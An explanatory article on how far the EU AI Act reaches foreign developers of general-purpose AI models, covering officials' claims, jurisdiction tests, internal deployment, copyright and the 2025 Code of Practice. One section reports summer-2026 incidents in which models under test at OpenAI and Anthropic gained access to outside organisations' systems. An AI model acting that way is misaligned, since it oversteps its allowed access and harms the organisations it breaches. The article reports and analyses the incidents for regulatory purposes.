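# EU officials' claims that the AI Act binds foreign developers of frontier AI models

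## What EU officials said about foreign developers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. GPAI models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 2023, most people called them foundation models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Most of the leading GPAI developers are American or Chinese, so EU politicians have had to explain what the law means for companies that do most of their work outside the EU.

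The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A provider comes under the GPAI rules when it places a model on the market, meaning when it first makes the model available in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, which the law firm White & Case (2024) defines as any organisation in the EU that has accepted the provider's written mandate to carry out its obligations. Heavier duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning those with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

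The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, then each settle a position and negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, spoke for it. From early 2022, Parliament's lead negotiators were the co-rapporteurs Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The trilogues ended in a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. The Commission also enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office.

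The 2021 proposal contained nothing on GPAI models. It sorted AI by use, such as recruitment or education, and a language model with no fixed use had no obvious place in it. Insiders differ on what changed this. *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024) introduces interviews in which the parliamentary official Peter Ide-Kostic names the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the main factor. Tudorache says the negotiators had already decided on a special regime about a month before the launch, and that ChatGPT confirmed their decision and helped them write the rules. Parliament had its version ready by spring 2023, but the trilogues did not settle the subject until the last night. When the deal was reached, experts told Fortune (2023) that only one existing model, GPT-4, would automatically cross the threshold for systemic risk. Its developer, OpenAI, is American, so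 the only company known to fall under the strictest part of the regime at the start was foreign.

### Tudorache in 2022

Tudorache's earlier view was different. In the second half of 2022, he spoke in Washington at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. (CSIS's transcript, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, is undated, but he mentions that the Czech Republic then held the Council presidency.) His host asked who gets regulated along the chain from chip maker to final user. Tudorache answered as if he were a firm that only writes the code. Because the code is not on the market and has no effects yet, he said, "I'm regulation free". He said responsibility would move to whoever fed data to the code and gave it a purpose that the law lists as risky. He also agreed that where one firm sells generic image-recognition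 software and another adapts it to a particular use, the second is the right one to regulate.

The scheme would have left developers of unfinished code equally free whatever their nationality, but it would also have left the makers of general models, most of them American, lightly regulated. In his interview in Lin's collection, Tudorache recalls that big American companies made much the same argument to him, saying that their models had no particular purpose, so the law should deal with the firms downstream. By then he considered it one of the arguments they used to escape responsibility.

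Tudorache was also modest at CSIS about the Act's influence abroad. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, which happens when companies adopt them worldwide or other governments copy them. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law. He said of AI, "We have to look at the Brussels effect differently," and he wanted definitions close to those already used by partner countries and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

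### Altman's threat and the replies

On 11 May 2023, Parliament's committees approved their text, including the new duties for model makers. Thirteen days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in London on a tour of European capitals. In *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, Perrigo (2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". Altman added that OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were technical limits. He mainly worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems. He also told Reuters that the draft was over-regulation and that he had heard it would "get pulled back". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023), one change he had in mind was a different definition of general-purpose AI systems.

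Breton replied on Twitter the next day. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023), and he rejected the idea that Europe's rules were holding up generative AI. He pointed to his proposed AI Pact, under which companies would voluntarily prepare for the Act early. He told Reuters that the rules protected citizens' security and well-being and that "this cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

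Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were just as firm. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*, a Reuters report published by ThePrint, Tudorache said he saw no "dilution happening anytime soon" and invited Altman to Parliament to put his case. Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels, according to two unnamed sources. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them. If OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, she said, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, expected some amendments but no change of course.

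On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. Mukherjee and Coulter report in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* that Lagodinsky was glad to be done with "threats and ultimatums". Van Sparrentak responded that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way".

Altman's reversal showed that OpenAI would not leave the EU over a draft, but not what it would do about a binding duty it could not meet. His earlier statement was conditional and concerned a draft that was still more than six months from its final form. Tudorache has since said that negotiators had by then dropped the idea of putting such models in the high-risk category, which was Altman's main objection.

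### From "no one will leave" to "developers everywhere"

In *Artificial intelligence*, a Commission statement of 18 June 2023, Breton called Europe "the world's largest digital market" and announced a trip to San Francisco to discuss the AI Pact with Altman and with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. On 27 June, after returning from California, he told Euronews that "No one will leave. No one," because no one could afford to (Mc Mahon and Liboreiro, *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules*). He said Altman had complained of being misinterpreted and had promised to follow the rules. Breton described himself as "the enforcer" and said that companies were there to follow the rules that politicians made, and that they would.

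Tudorache had by now left the position of 2022 behind. Back in Washington in September 2023, he told Axios that the EU could not afford to leave foundation models out of the law, "whether the big companies like it or not". The voluntary commitments that the White House had collected from AI companies would not suffice, he thought, because they relied on the companies' self-discipline. Benifei argued along the same lines that November, when OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman. Rules for the most powerful models had to be "enforceable", he said in remarks that Fortune (2023) carried, at a time when France, Germany and Italy were pushing for codes of conduct instead. (In March 2025 he was also among the lawmakers who protested that the draft Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to the GPAI duties, weakened the Act.)

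A search found no statement by Tudorache that the law itself binds companies outside the EU. The closest is a December 2023 interview with a magazine for investor-relations staff, in which he discusses the effect of the European market. He says in IR Magazine's *EU AI Act* (2023) that Europe has enough consumers "to not leave any company outside of Europe untouched", and that companies then tend to carry European standards into other markets. This is the ordinary Brussels effect, which he had wanted to see "differently" a year earlier. He also says that the law has "very sharp teeth" and cites fines of up to 7 percent of global revenue, though the ceiling is lower for providers of GPAI models. In Lin's collection, he says that the AI Office must be ready "to take on the likes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude", all American products.

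Benifei made the broadest statement in September 2025, during a visit to Washington. RegulatingAI, an organisation that runs a podcast on AI policy, hosted him and quoted him in a press release on 18 September as saying that the Act "regulates the developers everywhere in the world", including those in the US, China, Japan and the EU (RegulatingAI, 2025). The release names a podcast episode, but a search did not find the recording, so the wording relies on the host's account. The quoted sentence begins with a narrower description, "a set of rules for products to enter our market", and Benifei presents the worldwide effect as a consequence of those rules. In an article for The American Bazaar about an episode of the same podcast, Soumoshree Mukherjee quotes only the narrower claim that the Act applies to all developers "that want to put their products into the European market".

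### Legal reach, market pull and power to enforce

The officials claimed that the Act applies to developers abroad, that those developers will comply rather than leave the EU market, and that the EU can force unwilling developers to comply. Each of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, a company might ignore a law that applies to it, or follow rules for commercial reasons even if nobody could enforce them against it.

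Benifei's remark in Washington is a claim about the Act's legal reach. The full remark is largely agreed on, even among people who dislike the law. Nagrath (2026) wrote *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* for an American think tank that wants the Act simplified, but accepts that the Act binds any provider worldwide whose models or systems reach users in the EU. The second half of the remark would be wrong on its own, because a developer that keeps its model out of Europe altogether has no product entering the market.

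Breton's "no one will leave" is a prediction about the pull of the EU market. In the same interview he went on to discuss enforcement as if the market's size also determined what happens when a company stays and disobeys. Tudorache's "untouched" is also about market pull, while his "sharp teeth" refers to enforcement.

### Breton's market argument

Breton argues that all developers will comply because the EU is the biggest digital market in the world and none of them can afford to give it up.

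Whether the first premise is true depends on the measure. In his statement of 18 June, Breton referred to 440 million citizens, well above the population of the United States, and he told Euronews that the European market was the bigger of the two. But the United States has the larger economy, and Breton did not say how he was measuring a "digital market". The choice of measure hardly matters to the argument, since a market can be too valuable to lose without being the largest.

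The argument depends more on the second premise. A company weighs what it earns in Europe against what compliance costs, and Breton mentioned only the earnings. Staying probably did make financial sense for OpenAI in 2023. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, told Reuters at the time that nobody could leave out a single market with a 15-trillion-euro economy, and The Decoder pointed out that leaving would have handed the customers to Google. There was also a small precedent in Italy, where OpenAI brought ChatGPT back with new privacy measures after the data protection authority had it shut down in March 2023. In October 2025, with the first GPAI duties in force, the MEP Michael McNamara said that major American companies were complying because the European market is so significant and their margins there so high (Hersey, 2025, *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says*). He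 was less sure that the EU would withstand political pressure from Washington. These points don't apply to a developer with few European customers, or to the case Altman raised, in which a company cannot technically meet a requirement.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a company has choices other than full compliance and departure. It can launch a model months late in Europe, build a separate European version, or leave out the features that cause legal trouble. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, mentions American firms that responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate European versions, though it names no company or AI product. Breton could still say in all these cases that no one had left, which is partly why his forecast is hard to disprove.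 But for a European user, a model that arrives late or incomplete is a partial withdrawal.

Developers that stay may still be slow to cooperate. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave the EU access to its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests.

### The Brussels effect in AI

A separate European version of a product satisfies EU law without changing the product elsewhere, so it blocks the wider influence that Benifei had in mind when he spoke of setting "global standards". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) sets out the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of this influence, known as the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies apply EU standards to their whole business, as Apple and Google did with the GDPR. In its de jure form, other legislatures use EU law as a template, as California did in 2018 and Brazil in 2020. The theory requires a large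 market, a regulator with a strong reputation, and producers that cannot easily shift their business away from the regulated market (inelasticity) or cheaply supply it separately (non-divisibility).

GPAI models only partly meet the last condition. A company can easily switch off a chatbot feature in individual countries. But training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so it is hard for companies to limit duties that affect training, such as respecting copyright, to Europe. They can easily limit paperwork to Europe unless the Act requires them to publish it, as with the summary of training data, which people elsewhere can also read.

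The best recent evidence for the effect is the data behind the Brussels Times article, from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of what almost 3,000 companies worldwide disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. This shows that the Act has drawn attention well beyond Europe, but not that companies changed anything because of it, or that any changes extended outside their European business. A sample of firms that use AI is also weak evidence about the few that build frontier models.

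Crum doubts that the Act will repeat the success of the GDPR. Privacy law had decades of precedent to build on, whereas the risks of AI are still uncertain, which gives every government a reason to try its own approach. Companies may want some regulation anyway, because it helps customers trust their products. The market for AI may be less concentrated than that for internet platforms, and the Act is largely procedural and leaves much undecided. Crum therefore expects regulators to borrow from one another selectively, with the EU as one participant among several. This forecast dates from August 2025 and concerns the Act as a whole, and the point about concentration applies less to frontier models, which few companies can afford to train.

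At a G20 summit on innovation in September 2026, the Trump administration urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied that the United States was arriving at many of the same safeguards through state laws and court cases, as Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports. Tudorache had predicted this in Washington three years earlier. But Virkkunen attributed the similarity to both sides having "very similar concerns", and governments that worry about the same models can adopt similar rules without copying each other.

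## When a model made abroad falls under the Act

The rules behind Benifei's phrase "everywhere in the world" depend on where a developer supplies its model, regardless of where the model was trained. They cover a Californian company that offers a model in France, but not a French company that offers one only in California.

### The legal test

Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU. The July 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not this provision.

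Whether a company meets the test depends on the definitions in Article 3 of the Act. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the Union for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free or paid, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers.

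Many people use a model only through an AI system, the product built around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and tools. Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, covers this case. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. A company that offers Europeans only a chatbot built on its own model is therefore still the provider of that model.

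### Output used in the Union

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for professional purposes. The provision mentions only AI systems, although summaries of the Act often present it as a rule for AI in general.

Suppose a recruitment agency in Chicago uses a screening tool to rank candidates for a client in Munich, and nobody offers the tool in Europe. The agency and the tool's maker come under the Act because the client uses the ranking in Germany. This use does not make the company that trained the tool's language model a provider of a GPAI model, since nobody has supplied the model on the EU market.

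A developer with its own chatbot is also the provider of a system, so the output rule can apply to the chatbot. That rule triggers the requirements for systems, such as the bans on certain uses, but not the duties on systemic risk, which apply to providers of models. If the output rule also covered models, developers could hardly stay outside the Act, because text and code from any popular model eventually reach Europe.

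### Comparison with the GDPR

The GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. There must be signs that the company intends to serve them, such as prices in euros or references to European customers, and not just a website they can open.

The AI Act's test concerns the supply of a product, and its definitions don't mention the supplier's intentions. The AI Act and the GDPR can therefore give different results for the same company. A developer that sells access to a single European business has supplied its model on the EU market, even if it offers nothing to individuals. A developer that collects data about Europeans online and sells its model only in Asia has placed no model on the EU market. It might still come under the GDPR if the collection amounts to monitoring.

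### The authorised representative

Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The Act applies whether or not the provider does so, so a company can't escape the law by failing to name anyone.

The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, give the AI Office the information it needs when the Office makes a reasoned request, and cooperate in any action the Office takes over the model. The authorities can address the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. Foreign companies have a similar representative under the GDPR, but that representative does not have to check whether the company obeys the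 law.

Article 54 also requires a representative to end its mandate if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaching its obligations, and to immediately tell the AI Office why. This could give the Office an informant close to the company, but it may be of limited use because the provider chooses its own representative, which need only be established in the Union. A provider could appoint its European subsidiary, which would have little incentive to report its parent.

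Providers of open-source models need no representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights (the numbers that training produces), the architecture and information on usage are public. This exception does not cover models that present systemic risk, so a foreign company that gives away a frontier model must still appoint a representative.

### Hard cases

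The European Commission explains how it interprets these definitions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Orrick noted in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the final version ties every example of placing a model on the market to the Union or European market.

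An American developer may sell access to its model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market. Once the developer accepts European customers, it is supplying the model for use in Europe, even if the weights never leave the United States.

**Open weights that Europeans download.** Direct download is also on the recital's list, even if the model is free. The provider is the developer that publishes the model under its name, since a platform that only hosts the file has not developed anything. The requirement of a commercial activity leaves some doubt. A university group that publishes weights for other researchers can fairly argue that it falls outside the Act, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers cannot. The Act is less clear about how much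 a developer must do to keep Europeans out. Its definitions contain no equivalent of the GDPR's rule on websites that are merely accessible, so a developer that takes no steps to exclude Europe is in a weak position.

The definitions leave a gap when an American maker excludes the EU but a European firm builds the model into a product anyway. The maker has not supplied the model on the Union market, and the European firm has not developed it. Read literally, the definitions would leave the model on sale in Europe without a provider. The Commission treats the European firm as the provider if the maker has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, and otherwise treats the maker as the provider. A foreign developer can therefore avoid the GPAI duties by making that exclusion in its contract terms. The duties then fall on the European firm, which is badly placed to carry them out because it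 can't document how somebody else trained the model. A court might also object that the firm doesn't fit the definition of a provider.

**A model released only to selected partners.** The definition does not require a public release. Supplying the model to one European partner for use in its business is enough, even if the partner pays nothing. If all the partners are outside the Union, the developer has not supplied the model on the Union market, although a partner may later bring it in as part of a product. A developer could say that its partners are only helping to test the model, but this is more convincing for a short trial than for a partner that relies on the model in its daily work.

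**A model used only inside the company.** Recital 97 has an exception for a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission states in an FAQ on the guidelines that internal use counts as market placement if it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union.

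The European Commission's earlier Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, adds that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The later FAQ doesn't repeat this condition, though it matters most for foreign frontier developers, whose best internal models are likely to be in that class.

### Research, testing and internal use

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research from the Act. Paragraph 6 excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Paragraph 8 excludes any research, testing or development activity on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but testing in real-world conditions remains covered.

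AI companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use, but concludes that it covers most of it.

The main argument starts with the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which means supplying it for first use to a deployer or for the supplier's "own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between outside customers and staff, so a company that gives its own employees an internal system has arguably put it into service.

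The next premise is that a bare model can do little inside a company until engineers connect it to tools, data and computing power and give it permissions, at which point it is part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of the provider's own system and that system is in service. The rules for GPAI models therefore apply, even though Article 2(1)(a) refers only to placing models on the market, not to putting them into service.

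Pistillo also identifies other ways the Act might apply. "Placing on the market" might include use within the supplier's own business, since commercial activity has a broad meaning in EU product law. Pistillo doubts this reading, because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. If European employees use an internal system, the company could be a deployer in the Union. And if a company runs a system abroad and passes the results to its European staff, it could come under the output rule. In these last two cases, only the Act's rules for systems would apply.

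For a developer abroad, the main argument is weakest on the phrase "in the Union". If a company's engineers use an internal system in San Francisco and nobody uses it in Europe, the company has not, on any natural reading, put it into service for its own use in the Union. Pistillo acknowledges that the phrase is unclear and gives use by staff in EU offices as an example that would count. Whether the Act applies to an American company's internal models may then depend on whether the company has given an office in Dublin, for example, access to them.

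The argument's reliance on Recital 97 is also open to challenge. Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption in another recital because recitals can't depart from the articles. An opponent could raise the same objection to using Recital 97 to treat a model that never left the company as "on the market". Pistillo replies that a recital may still clarify what an article means. Recital 97's exception for internal processes, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, is another potential problem for the argument. If the Commission's earlier answer is right, that exception doesn't help frontier developers.

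Pistillo argues that the research exclusion in paragraph 6 is narrow because of the words "specifically" and "sole". Recital 25 also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the system is in service. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work on products and production. By that standard, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault would be exempt, but a system that improves the company's training methods would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the GDPR counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research.

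Pistillo argues that paragraph 8 protects work on a model before anyone puts it to use, and that the protection ends when the company deploys the model to customers or its own staff. This reading fits the wording well, but it gives little support for applying the Act to a model that its developer has only tested.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to the systems of outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission, however, says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

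Constantin (2026) reports lawyers' objection that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Paragraph 8 supports them by explicitly naming testing, and so does the definition of a GPAI model, which has an exception for development work before market placement. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a more general point in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. He says the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and experts have not settled what the AI Office may do about a model before its release.

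Article 3 defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. That describes a planned trial, so it is a poor fit for a model accidentally reaching real organisations during a test that was supposed to stay contained.

The Commission instead relies on the idea of a model's lifecycle. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Under the guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about a separate testing incident in May. That acknowledgement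 makes sense only if the Commission believes the Act can apply during testing.

The articles give this view some support. Providers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". They must also notify the European Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold, and they may know this before training ends. If paragraph 8 exempted everything before release, these duties would lose much of their purpose. The Commission concluded in its earlier questions and answers that some obligations apply to the development of models intended for the market. It also promised to clarify the subject, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

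A lawyer for the companies could accept that the duties cover events before a model's release and still argue that a company need not meet the risk assessment duty until release. On that view, a company breaks the law if it launches a model in Europe without dealing with what went wrong in testing, but the accident itself is not a breach.

The Commission has a better reply if the model under test was a version of one already available in Europe. Its guidelines treat everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, both before and after it is placed on the market. Paragraph 8 excludes only activity before placement, so it would no longer apply, and the company's risk duties for the model would already be in force. The companies could respond that the guidelines aren't binding and that a heavily retrained version is a different model. The Commission can't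 use this reply for a model from a new pre-training run that nobody in Europe has used, and the lawyers' objection is much stronger in that case.

According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. The answer matters for judging how serious the risk to the Union was, but Article 2(1)(a) doesn't depend on where the damage occurs. The GPAI rules don't apply to a model that nobody has supplied in the Union, even if it breaks into a company in Paris. The output rule doesn't cover such a break-in either, because it applies only to systems and because it is a stretch to call a break-in a "use" of a system's output.

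## What foreign providers must do, and the 2025 Code of Practice

A foreign developer whose model falls under the Act has legal duties. The July 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary document that describes ways to meet them. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, still has the same duties.

### Duties of every provider

Under Article 53, a provider of a GPAI model must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information about the model's abilities and limits to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template.

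These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models that were on the market before then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Providers of open-source models need not prepare the two kinds of documentation, unless the model presents systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. These rules matter especially for Chinese developers, many of which publish the weights of their best models.

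### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure, which for an American company may mean a data centre in Texas.

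Whether a model belongs to this class depends mainly on training compute. For a typical language model, developers estimate this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters.

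Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is more than three times the 10^25 threshold, so a provider that intends the model for the EU market must notify the Commission, wherever the training takes place. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces a far smaller example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, as in the guidelines. That is too little even for an ordinary GPAI model, since the Commission's summary *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* puts the lower limit at 10^23 for models that generate language. According to the same summary, the 10^25 threshold is under review.

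Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, from when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will". The model in the example would reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. But its developer would know much earlier, because companies plan training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, as Recital 112 notes.

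The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risks despite its size. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified, it can still put the model in this class on its own initiative.

### Copyright and training outside Europe

The copyright duty reaches furthest into what companies do abroad. EU law permits text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of content) unless the rightholder has opted out by reserving the right in a machine-readable way. A newspaper in Madrid, for example, might opt out in its robots.txt file, which lists pages that web crawlers should not visit.

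Under Recital 106, anyone who places a GPAI model on the EU market should respect these opt-outs "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying takes place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital applies this rule only to the copyright policy, not to the public summary.

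The objection is that copyright is territorial. If a company copies the Madrid newspaper onto a server in Virginia, American law governs the copying. Article 53 requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", but if Union law does not govern copying in Virginia, a company could comply fully and still ignore the opt-out there. Only the recital goes further, and a recital cannot add a duty that the article lacks. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls this an "extraterritorial gap".

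The reply relies on the difference between the AI Act and copyright law, which *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) also examines. Article 53 sets a condition for supplying the model in Europe, and a company that does not want to meet it can stay out of that market. Article 53 does not make the copying in Virginia illegal or entitle the newspaper to damages. The law firm Freshfields reads Article 53 this way and concludes that developers would have to respect opt-outs globally unless they keep the model out of the EU.

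EU law has set such conditions before. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that companies may not use data from animal tests done abroad to prove that a cosmetic is safe for the EU market. The case is good evidence that the EU can make market access depend on conduct elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it has done so here, because the cosmetics ban was in an article, while the words about other jurisdictions are only in a recital. Still, Article 53 names opt-outs, and a crawler run from Virginia can detect and obey them as easily as one run from Paris. The recital's reading therefore fits the article well, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still treats the question as unsettled, along with what counts as a machine-readable opt-out beyond robots.txt.

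Even on the broad reading, the Act gives the newspaper limited help. Under Recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but does not check the training data work by work. The newspaper would have to bring its own case under copyright law. It might do better to sue over what the model produces in Europe. The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that memorised song lyrics reproduced by a model are infringing copies.

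### The drafting of the Code

Article 55 does not specify which risks a provider must test for, or how much testing is enough. The Code was meant to fill in such details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. Around a thousand participants, including the developers, could comment.

The final Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to obey robots.txt and to give rightholders a contact point for complaints. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Its signatories must adopt a written framework for managing those risks and send the AI Office a report on each model.

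The third draft, of March 2025, caused the dispute in which Benifei took part. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) describes how the drafts changed. The first required providers to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation that endangered fundamental rights or democratic values. The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights, including discrimination, to a list that providers could choose to consider.

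Benifei and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Virkkunen that this "was never the intention" of their agreement. They argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. They said a model's capabilities or reach decide whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class, but the provider of any model in that class must assess every kind of risk in the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights. They also said a code of practice could not narrow what legislators had agreed, and called the attempt "dangerous, undemocratic".

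American AI companies had been lobbying harder against parts of the Act, and in February Vice President JD Vance had warned European governments in Paris that "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies" would be a "terrible mistake". Benifei thought that American pressure had played a part, and that giving in was naive because "it would never be enough" for the Trump administration. The Commission did not directly deny that the draft weakened the Act. A spokesperson told Meyer that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Virkkunen had previously insisted that the EU applied its technology rules consistently to companies from every country, but this does not address a complaint that the rules had become weaker for all of them.

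The lawmakers got part of what they wanted. The final Code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for systemic risks. But it names only four risks that they must assess for every model in the class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that in July 2025 Benifei and McNamara, who by then co-chaired Parliament's AI working group, welcomed the "compromise" as a necessary first layer of protection but worried about its implementation.

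### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. At least ten are from outside the EU, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral is the main European developer on the list.

Some companies signed the Code with more enthusiasm than others. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced Google would sign but feared that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

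Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent, are not on the list of signatories either.

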